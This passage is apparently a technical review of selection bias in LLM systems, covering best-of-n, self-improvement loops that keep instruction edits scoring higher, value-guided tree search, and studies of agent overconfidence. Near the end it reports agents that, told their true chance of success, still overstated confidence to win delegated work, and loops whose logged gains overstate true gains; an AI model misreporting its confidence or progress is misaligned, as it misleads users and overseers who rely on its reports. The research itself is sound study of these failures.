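For *f* = 5%, a repair that passes has a 95% chance of being correct if half of all repairs are correct, but only a 17% chance if 1% are. This chance does not depend on the number of attempts. When 1% of repairs are correct, going from 16 attempts to 100 raises the chance that at least one repair passes from 63% to 99.8%, but the repair that passes is still wrong five times out of six.

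Luck can also affect exact scores when the candidate will handle many future tasks, as an instruction or a new version of the agent's software would. Even if a test grades every answer correctly, the average over 16 tasks is a noisy estimate of performance on other tasks.

### Training on the winners

Huang and colleagues say best-of-n is widely used in the later training of leading models. Developers can train a model to imitate the winning answers, as Digi-Q does with the best of 16 commands. The effect on the inflation then depends on whether the scorer's errors are temporary.

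With 16 candidates and *s* = *e* = 1, the winners have an average quality of 1.25. Suppose the new model's answers match that average. If each scoring has fresh errors, they also score 1.25 on average, and the inflation disappears. If the scorer always makes the same error on the same kind of answer, and the new model has learned to write the kind it overrates, they score 2.50 on average and are overrated by 1.25, as much as the winners were.

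If the candidates keep varying as much as before, a second round with the same scorer adds another 1.25 of quality and another 1.25 of inflation. The winner then has a quality of 2.50 but a score of 5.00. This resembles propagation in Q-learning, since the excess from one step becomes the starting point for the next. But Q-learning copies an inflated number into the estimate for an earlier decision, while imitation copies the behaviour that received the inflated score. Scoring later rounds with a sufficiently different scorer would therefore expose the excess.

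### Loops that keep a change if it scores better

Some systems improve themselves by editing their own instructions, tools or software and keeping a change if it raises their score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied how selection noise affects such loops.

In Hu and Tang's loops, a language model received its current instruction and four examples of its own mistakes, then wrote up to four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored each version on a fixed set of *selection items*. If the best new version scored higher than the current one, it became the new *incumbent*, the version that the next proposals have to beat. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance. They ran the loops for 20 generations and measured true performance on 600 items held out from the loop.

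Only items where two instructions give different results add noise to the comparison. If the variance per item is 0.1, near the middle of the observed range, the standard error of a measured gain is 7.9 percentage points with 16 items and 2.0 with 256.

Greedy acceptance can overstate progress even when each comparison is unbiased. Suppose a new instruction is truly worse than the current one by *e*, and the measured difference has normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation *e*. The loop accepts only the 16% of such proposals that appear to be improvements, and among these the measurement overstates the true difference by 1.53*e* on average. The average logged gain is therefore 0.53*e*, although each accepted change caused a loss of *e*.

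Harmful proposals were common. When Hu and Tang measured every proposal on the held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent. They also tested a version of the inflation formula that allows for errors the candidates share. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal one, it predicted the ratio of true to measured advantage with an average error of 0.034. With 16 items, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage.

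### The pre-registered results

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before starting the main study. They tested greedy acceptance on TREC (classifying questions by the type of answer they seek), Banking77 (classifying bank customers' messages) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and each combination of model, task and number of selection items had eight runs. In the table, the *gap* is the final instruction's score on the selection items minus its accuracy on the held-out items. The *true gain* is its improvement over the starting instruction on the held-out items. All figures are in percentage points.

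| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 64 items | Gap, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 64 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the evaluation without giving the model more information for its proposals.

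Using more selection items did not always produce a better instruction. On TREC, the true gain rose with the number of items for both models, but on GSM8K it did not rise significantly. On Banking77, loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. An earlier exploratory study found a larger loss on Banking77, but the main study did not reproduce it.

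The loops edited instructions, not model weights, and Hu and Tang did not test agents or programming tasks. An agent's results often vary between runs of the same instruction, which would add noise. Hu and Tang's model predicts that this added noise would increase inflation if it differs between candidates.

### Stronger starting points and prompt optimizers

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved a lot with its first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, and later rewrites added nothing on average. Hu and Tang therefore restarted it from a competent instruction, which left less room for improvement.

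They also tested two *prompt optimizers*, programs that search for better instructions. GEPA rewrites an instruction after reviewing its failures, keeps a pool of versions and returns the one with the highest score on a validation set. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed pool of instructions and searches it using a statistical model that predicts which are likely to score well. The table compares gains on the selection or validation items with gains on the held-out items. The loop results average eight runs, and the optimizer results average five.

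| System | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, competent start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, competent start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
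| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's internal scores overstated its gain on TREC by 26.5 points, and MIPROv2's internal scores overstated its gain on Banking77 by 6.6 points. GEPA's published accuracy comes from separate test sets.

GEPA's true gains did not grow with the size of the validation set. All its runs in the table had the same budget of 2,250 evaluation calls, so it could search far more when the validation set was small. With 16 items, GEPA's pool contained 91 programs on average, compared with nine for 256 items. The larger pool gave it more chances both to find a good program and to pick one that scored well by luck. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same proposals with either validation set, and the larger set doubled its true gain on TREC.

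For GEPA with 16 items, the observed inflation was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the inflation formula predicted, perhaps because GEPA had already used the validation set to build the pool of candidates it chose from.

### Lock-in

The loops reuse the same items for each selection, so the top-scoring instruction keeps any lucky answers that helped it win. A new instruction has to beat that inflated score, and Hu and Tang call the possible result *lock-in*.

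Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 selection items right. A new instruction with a true accuracy of 70% must get at least 13 right to replace it. If its answers are independent of the incumbent's, it does so only 25% of the time. If the incumbent had scored 10, close to its true level, the better instruction would have replaced it 66% of the time. A rewrite may inherit some of the incumbent's lucky answers, which makes replacement easier.

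A lucky score can keep a worse instruction from being replaced (lock-in). The error in that score persists because these loops never score the kept instruction on new items, whereas a Q-learning agent tries an overrated action again and can correct its estimate.

The evidence is consistent with lock-in but does not prove that lock-in caused the results. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted in the first generation were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the model predicted for a fresh selection set. For changes accepted after an earlier one, the measured gains were too high by only 5.2 points, although the model predicted 9.7 for fresh sets. An incumbent whose score was inflated by luck would cause this shortfall from the prediction, because each new candidate's gain is measured against that score.

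Each accepted change adds its own overstatement to the inflation already in the incumbent's score, so the total inflation still rose. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the chance error in the starting instruction's score.

Drawing new selection items in every generation would remove the luck carried over in the incumbent's score but add new noise each time. Hu and Tang tried this in three exploratory runs on TREC with 64 items. The loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and their true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, an inflated incumbent score may keep the loop from accepting some of them. But this was a small test in a single setting.

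### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tested three alternatives to greedy acceptance in the main study. The first accepted a change only if it passed a significance test at the 5% level. The second, a Bayesian rule, combined the measured gain with results from earlier pilot runs and accepted a change only if the expected true gain was positive. The third, select-then-confirm, chose the best candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

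None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind on average (p = 0.06), and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind (p = 0.19). On TREC, the significance test finished 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one. It accepted only one change in eight runs with the larger model.

Select-then-confirm uses the same idea as the double estimator and has the same drawback: the choice is less reliable because it is based on only half the data. Berman and colleagues describe a related problem in business experiments where a new treatment has to beat a well-tested default. Correcting the bias makes the estimated gain noisier, so the experimenter may no longer be able to tell whether the new treatment is worth adopting.

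The Bayesian rule did help when Hu and Tang examined single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28 points, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. In whole runs with reused items, lock-in may already reduce how many changes greedy acceptance makes, in which case a stricter rule would add less.

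Hu and Tang corrected the reported gain more reliably by scoring the starting instruction and the late-stage incumbent on 64 items not used for selection. For runs with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias of 10.8 points and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. It required 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score candidates. The error was still about as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

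## Search guided by a learned value estimate

Unlike best-of-n selection, which chooses once among finished attempts, a guided search chooses repeatedly among unfinished ones. At each step, the language model writes several possible next steps, a scorer rates them, and the search continues only from the highest-rated. A good scorer saves computation because the search drops hopeless attempts early, but a bad one can make the search drop every attempt that would have succeeded.

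The scorer is usually a *value model*, which predicts the chance that an unfinished attempt will succeed, or a *process reward model* (PRM), which rates whether each step is correct. Most of the experiments below concern mathematics, but *KARL* (2026) applies value-guided search to agents that look up information, using a value model with 4 billion parameters. Searching over an agent's commands also requires a way to return to earlier states. A developer can copy an isolated computer and try several commands on the copies, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

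### One small tree

Suppose an agent can start a repair in two ways, A and B, and can continue each in two ways. Repairs that start with A succeed 50% of the time and those that start with B 40%, whichever continuation the agent chooses. The value model's estimates are correct for A and B but wrong for the continuations.

| Unfinished attempt | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
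| A1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| A2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of unfinished attempts, the beam width. With a width of 1, it keeps A and then A1, which is worth 0.50. With a width of 2, it keeps both A and B, rates all four continuations, and keeps B1 and A1. If it then returns the attempt with the higher estimate, it returns B1, which is worth only 0.40. The wider beam does worse here because it keeps B, whose continuation B1 is overrated.

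*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds a search tree in rounds. Each round moves down from the starting state, favouring branches with high values or few visits, and adds a new state at the bottom. It then estimates the new state's value and passes the estimate up to every state above it. The classic method gets this estimate by simulating from the new state to the end. According to *GLIDE* (2026), some recent systems for language models use a learned value function instead, because simulating to the end takes a lot of computation.

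The step that passes values up is called the *backup*. Suppose the search has visited each of the four continuations once.

| Backup | Value of A | Value of B | Value of the starting state | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | A |
| Maximum | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | B |

Taking the maximum reproduces the Q-learning target, which is the highest estimate among the next actions when the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1. This gives the starting state a value of 0.60, although no action there is worth more than 0.50. Taking the average gives 0.45, which is too low because it includes visits to B that a good agent would not make. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes both kinds of error and links the overestimate to the maximum in Q-learning.

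UCT, the standard form of MCTS, uses the average, as *HAVER* (2024) notes. But UCT also visits branches with higher estimates more often, which moves the average towards the maximum. If it visited B1 nine times and B2 once, and the value model returned the same estimates each time, B's average would rise to 0.56. Averaging therefore protects against inflation only if later visits add new information, which they usually do because they reach deeper states. If the estimates for those states are accurate, the average for B1 falls towards 0.40.

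A compromise is the power mean, where $w_i$ is the share of visits that went to option *i*:

$$\left(\sum_i w_i\,\hat{Q}_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the average, and as *p* grows it approaches the maximum. In the small tree with equal visits, *p* = 2 gives 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B, so the search still chooses A. With *p* = 5 the values are 0.51 and 0.52, so it chooses B. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) explains that developers usually prefer the average when they can run only a few simulations and the maximum when they can run many.

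### When the inflation adds up

Beam search recomputes its estimates at every step, so the inflation does not accumulate. Suppose each step offers four equally good continuations, whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.10 on average. At the next step, the value model rates the longer attempts and the search discards the old estimates, so after ten steps the highest estimate is still too high by about 0.10, not 1. If the value model fails to detect a mistake early in the text, it may fail again at every later step, but the resulting error does not grow.

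Wrong choices add up over the course of a search. If each step has a 5% chance of dropping the last attempt that could succeed, only 36% of searches still have one after 20 steps. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how scoring noise can rank a hopeless attempt above every promising one, and finds that the risk grows with the depth of the reasoning. A wider beam reduces the risk, because several errors must then coincide for the search to fail, but does not remove it.

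Small errors can accumulate even if the system samples its next step in proportion to the value estimates instead of taking the maximum. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which correct answers contain only the letters *a* and *b*, in any order, and the value model overrates every text that ends in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the system writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 400 letters then contains about 210 *a*'s on average instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation.

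Recomputing an estimate also cannot undo a move the agent has already made. In the dispute over 100, if an inflated estimate leads the agent to reject a good offer on its first move, a later accurate estimate cannot reverse the rejection.

When a search backs up the maximum value at each step, its overestimate grows as it looks further ahead. With four continuations per step, a search one, two or three steps deep compares 4, 16 or 64 endings. With the same errors as before, it overestimates the value of the starting state by 0.10, 0.18 or 0.23 on average. Q-learning with fresh errors at every step would overestimate it by 0.10, 0.21 or 0.31. The search accumulates less error because the value model's errors enter only at the endings.

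The inflation can persist after the search if a developer trains on the results. A value model trained to predict maximum backups is doing Q-learning with a longer look-ahead, so its overestimates can propagate. Real outcomes of the searched attempts are safer targets, but they reflect the model's performance with search and may be too high for the model alone. A policy trained to imitate the chosen steps copies only the choices, as with best-of-n. *PRO-Step* (2026) takes a related approach, using tree-search values to rank possible next steps and build pairs for preference training. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) names two systems, ReST-MCTS and rStar-Math, that use searched attempts to improve both the policy and the reward model.

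This route may be uncommon in current agents. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that training with tree search can bring only modest gains over GRPO-style methods, and that DeepSeek had difficulty using it to improve R1 repeatedly.

### Experiments in which more search did not help

Search can fail because it selects overrated candidates or because the scorer can't tell good candidates from bad ones. To separate these causes, an experimenter could sample many continuations of every candidate and compare each estimate with the actual success rate. If the estimates are right on average across all candidates but too high for the selected ones, selection causes the overestimation. If they are equally too high for all candidates, the scorer itself is biased upward. The main results below are success rates, which are only indirect evidence of the cause.

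Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRM-guided beam search with repeated sampling, which draws the same number of finished attempts independently. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on the school problems in GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. With one attempt per problem, beam search had coverage more than 20 percentage points higher on GSM8K. With 32 attempts, its coverage was about 5 points lower on GSM8K and nearly 30 points lower on MATH.

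They then examined failed searches guided by a value model, sampling up to 16 continuations of each candidate to see whether any succeeded. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search reached a step with at least one candidate that could succeed, but discarded every such candidate.

Misranking was therefore a major cause, but random noise alone can't explain it. When Yu and colleagues replaced the eight highest-rated of 64 candidates with a nearly random choice of eight, a promising candidate survived more often, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on problems from difficulty levels absent from the training data. If all the estimates had equal, independent noise, the top eight would contain a promising candidate at least as often as a random eight. The value model must have been biased towards bad candidates, been noisier for them, or given its highest ratings to similar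 candidates that failed together. Beam search also reduces variety, which can lower coverage, so part of the loss may not involve overestimation.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, attribute such failures directly to overestimation. In their model, one of *n* candidates is correct and has a quality advantage of Δ, and all scores have normal errors with standard deviation σ. They calculate that the highest wrong score overtakes the correct candidate's score, on average, at about

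$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. This limit is 2.6 if the advantage equals the noise and about 16 if it is 2.33 times as large.

The experiments tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. Candidates were scored either by a PRM or by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it. Lower perplexity gave a higher score. A beam width of 4 gave 16 candidates per step, and a width of 1 involved no selection. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

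| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The choice of scorer clearly mattered, but the formula does not explain the declines. If Δ equals σ, a set of four candidates is over the limit, yet the correct one still gets the highest score 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. As with best-of-n, choosing the highest-scoring candidate can do worse than a random pick only if the scorer favours wrong answers or is noisier for them. The two declines were no larger than about 1.5 standard errors, so chance may account for some of them.

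Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 biology questions that a single sample answered correctly and the widest beam got wrong. The beam's wrong answers consistently scored higher than the single sample's correct ones. However, a search for high scores will usually find them whether its answer is right or wrong. A fair test would also include questions that only the beam answered correctly.

In another comparison, search did not help but did little harm. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model and its matching PRM on 23 sets of problems. Choosing the best of eight finished attempts averaged 72.7% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the best beam search and 71.2% for MCTS. The differences were not statistically significant, although the searches generated considerably more text. The PRM's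 scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, which suggests that it scores unfinished work poorly. A weak correlation reduces the benefit of search, but it does not show that the PRM overestimated the selected steps.

The most direct test of inflation in search used Atari games. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added look-ahead search with an exact simulator to trained agents. Looking one step ahead often lowered scores, sometimes to the level of random play. The agents had rarely tried actions other than their preferred ones, so their value estimates were noisier for the states those other actions led to.

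For example, with four actions and three steps of look-ahead, 16 endings begin with the preferred action and 48 with another. If the errors have standard deviations of 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, the highest estimates are too high by about 0.18 and 0.45 on average, so the search can easily choose a worse action. Hallak and colleagues estimated the difference between these two overestimates and subtracted it from the values of the other actions. Scores then rose with the depth of the search and more than doubled in several games. This supports the view that inflated estimates were the cause, although they also tuned the size of the correction to improve scores.

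Despite this problem, new agents could still be trained with search. In Ms. Pac-Man, increasing the search depth from one step to four raised the score after two days of training from 1,644 to 4,021. An agent that searches during training visits the states its search rates highly, so the results can correct its value estimates for those states.

### Ways to reduce the damage

Training a value model on real outcomes can make search useful. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million completed solutions, each labelled by whether its final answer was correct. Their search chose among blocks of 4,096 tokens, so it made far fewer selections than one that chooses after every line.

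With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and a budget of 256 attempts, the search averaged 45.7% on four mathematics competitions. A vote among independent attempts averaged 43.2% when weighted by the same value model and 39.7% when unweighted. Because the search and the weighted vote use the same value model, the 2.5-point difference between them comes from selecting during the attempt. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 64 attempts, however, an unweighted vote beat the search on one competition, 67.0% to 59.6%.

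The search also ended with a weighted vote, which adds up the estimates of all attempts that reach the same answer. Wang and colleagues found that this worked much better than returning the highest-rated attempt. A vote makes it harder for one overrated attempt to determine the result.

A search can also finish each attempt and use the actual result instead of an estimate. The agent in the failing-program example could run the tests at the end of each branch. Finishing an attempt helps less if a learned model still scores it. When Yu and colleagues completed each candidate once and had the same value model rate the completed version, the search kept a promising candidate only 1.7 percentage points more often on MATH.

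Other methods account for how unreliable each estimate is. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) divides each value by its uncertainty, which penalizes doubtful candidates. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove that under their assumptions, total loss grows linearly in a standard search but can grow more slowly in one that accounts for uncertainty.

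Uncertainty can also be a reason to keep a candidate. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a search that draws a random value from each candidate's range of plausible values and keeps the candidates with the highest draws, so candidates with uncertain estimates sometimes survive. The table shows coverage on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Attempts | Repeated sampling | Ordinary value-guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
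|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

At 16 attempts, the method removed most of the loss but did not beat repeated sampling. With one attempt, it did worse than ordinary search. Joo and Klabjan instead keep candidates that score well and differ from one another, and report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search. Rohatgi and colleagues let the system delete recent text and try again, and prove that this prevents a broad class of value errors from accumulating as the text gets longer.

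A second value model with independent errors would help in the small tree. The first model would still score B1 highest among the continuations of B, but the second model's estimates would average 0.40 for B1 and 0.50 for A1, so the search would usually return to A. The benefit would disappear if both models overrated B1.

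## Whether agents' overconfidence is evidence of the bias, and which tests would tell

Agents regularly overestimate their chances of success. Maximization bias carried over from training would produce this overconfidence, but so would several other causes. Most studies measure overconfidence by comparing an agent's predictions with its results. They can't identify the cause because they don't compare agents that differ only in training method.

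### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model then read each repair, without seeing test results, and estimated the probability that it was correct. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models for an estimate before they started. They ran each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times per model, which gives a fairly accurate success rate.

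| Agent | Task | Time of estimate | Average estimate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repair | After the work | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair | After the work | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair | After the work | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line | Before the work | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Command line | Before the work | 77% | 55% |
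| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line | Before the work | 80% | 42% |

For the command-line tasks, the average estimate is the success rate plus the overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues report. Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded 13 percentage points more often than Qwen3.5-9B and its average estimate was 3 points lower, so its overconfidence shrank mainly because it performed better. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident of the three, although its training pipeline used a learned critic. It is also much larger than the other two, so the comparison is weak evidence about critics.

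Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence in every model they tested, both on 1,140 short Python tasks and on 499 longer software repairs. They also tested whether the models' confidence estimates affected their decisions. A model received nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one, and could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them.

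After eight contracts, every model still put its chance of success above 50%. Their decisions were roughly rational given these estimates, so they accepted too many contracts and lost money. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, although its stated estimates fell much less. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit.

Agents are also overconfident on much longer projects. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on some cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. When asked to forecast that score, all 14 models overestimated it, by 21 points out of 100 on average. Their 80% confidence intervals contained the true score in only 55% of runs.

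### Contests between agents

In mutual optimism, both sides of a dispute overrate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, looked for it in 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. Exactly one side wins each debate, so accurate forecasts from the two sides would average 50%, whoever won.

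The models' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% after the first speech and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the models were told that their chance was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

In the dispute over 100, where a fight costs each side 15, a side expects more than half of the total from fighting if it puts its chance of winning above 65%. Two copies could therefore barely settle with the opening confidence of 64.1%, and couldn't settle with the closing confidence of 75.2%.

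Prasad and Nguyen could not compare forecasts with results in individual debates, because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. Games avoid this problem. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) used a variant of chess in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and the opponent wins by capturing the royal piece. On each turn, a model chose a move and separately stated how likely each enemy piece was to be royal.

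In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces to which it had given at least a 50% probability of being royal, and only one was. This sample exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal. But across all turns on which it was uncertain which enemy piece was royal, the model's probabilities were less accurate than giving each enemy piece an equal probability.

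Joshi's game has a clear winner, but the forecasts were about a hidden piece, not the chance of winning. Conflict simulations often don't measure the expected chance of winning either. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on earlier work that scored how far models escalated simulated crises, and adds measures of legal and moral risk. A model could escalate without expecting to win, so escalation scores can't establish mutual optimism. A better test would be to ask both players in a game like Joshi's to estimate their chance of winning, then compare the estimates with the results.

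### Choosing the best option so far

An agent's choices could also reveal a bias, even if it never states an estimate. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models text bandit tasks that listed the buttons and the rewards so far. After 50 turns with ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had tried only 65% of the buttons, and the 2-billion-parameter model 40%. The larger models mostly repeated whichever button had given the best rewards.

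This behaviour resembles persistence, since a button the model ignores gets no new trials to correct its record. But the models behaved this way before Schmied and colleagues trained them on these tasks with reinforcement learning. Training the smallest model with a policy gradient and observed rewards, without a learned critic, first reduced the share of buttons it tried and then raised it by 12% after 30,000 updates. Adding a reward for untried buttons raised the share further, from about 50% to 70%.

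Inflated estimates also don't explain many of the greedy choices. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to apply a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried options. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations, but when it did, it acted on that result only 21% of the time. In another 58% of those cases, it pressed the best of the buttons already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

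### From a training estimate to a stated probability

In principle, a critic's estimate and an agent's stated confidence can refer to the same quantity. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the confidence an agent should state at each step as the probability that it will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and there is no discounting, that probability is the state value, which the critic estimates.

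However, the critic's estimate is an output that developers normally discard after training, while the stated probability is text generated by the policy. For maximization bias to explain stated overconfidence, it would have to inflate an estimate during training, and that estimate would have to change the policy in a way that affects how the agent judges new tasks.

GRPO has no critic, so the inflation would have to come from a scorer or a selection step. One model's result in the debates suggests that high confidence doesn't require a critic. The model, a small one that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the GRPO-trained DeepSeek-R1, had the highest opening confidence, 79%. This is only one model, though, and several others were nearly as confident.

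Stated probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points with the same model and the same repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about as much for correct repairs as for faulty ones, so the estimates became no better at distinguishing the two.

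An agent may have an accurate estimate of its chance of being correct and still report a different one. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user decides whether to delegate a task after hearing how confident the agent is. Even when the experimenters told language-model agents their true chance of being correct, the agents did not report it honestly. Agents can therefore overstate their confidence to get work.

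The evidence is mixed on whether stated probabilities guide action. In the contract experiment, they strongly predicted which contracts a model accepted. In Joshi's game, when the model had named at least two candidates for the royal piece, 74% of its captures were of pieces it had not named.

### Other causes of overconfidence

Language models learn from human text, and people are often overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at about 65% on average. A model that imitates such people would put its own chance of winning above 50% even before any reinforcement learning.

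Training on human preferences may add to this. Joshi cites evidence that reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores regardless of quality, which would push the policy towards confident wording. This resembles the winner's curse, because the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. But the reward model overrates confident answers even before the policy is trained against it, and collecting more scores from it would not correct this.

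GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards is another possible cause of overconfidence when training rewards the probabilities a model states, as Bereket and Leskovec showed. However, the formula that Ye and colleagues derived implies that this division can also flatten forecasts.

Agents may also overrate themselves on hard tasks because they can't distinguish them from easy ones and so give similar estimates for both. The reviewing agents of Kaddour and colleagues had this problem. Their estimate for a randomly chosen correct repair was higher than their estimate for a randomly chosen faulty one only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

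The choice of tasks can make this ignorance look like overconfidence. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks that look equally difficult to it, and predicts a 60% chance of success on each. Its forecasts are accurate on average. If a benchmark keeps all 40 tasks that the agent failed but only 20 of those it solved, the agent will succeed on 33% of the benchmark while still predicting 60%.

Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent already scored well, as designers of difficult benchmarks commonly do. In the debates, the choice of topics can't explain the overconfidence, because accurate forecasts must average 50% on any set of topics. The debates are therefore better evidence that models overrate themselves, although they don't show why.

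### What maximization bias would predict

Choosing the highest of several estimates inflates the winner's estimate, but it does not make the estimates of all the options too high on average. Suvarna and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B solved one task in 1 of 32 attempts but judged 31 of the 32 successful. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review other models' repairs, which the reviewers had no part in choosing, and the reviewers' estimates were also too high. A general tendency to approve finished work explains both results better than selection does.

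The size of the bias should also follow a pattern. Suppose a training method compares *k* equally good options, has tried each one *N* times, and the rewards have a standard deviation of σ. With roughly normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by about

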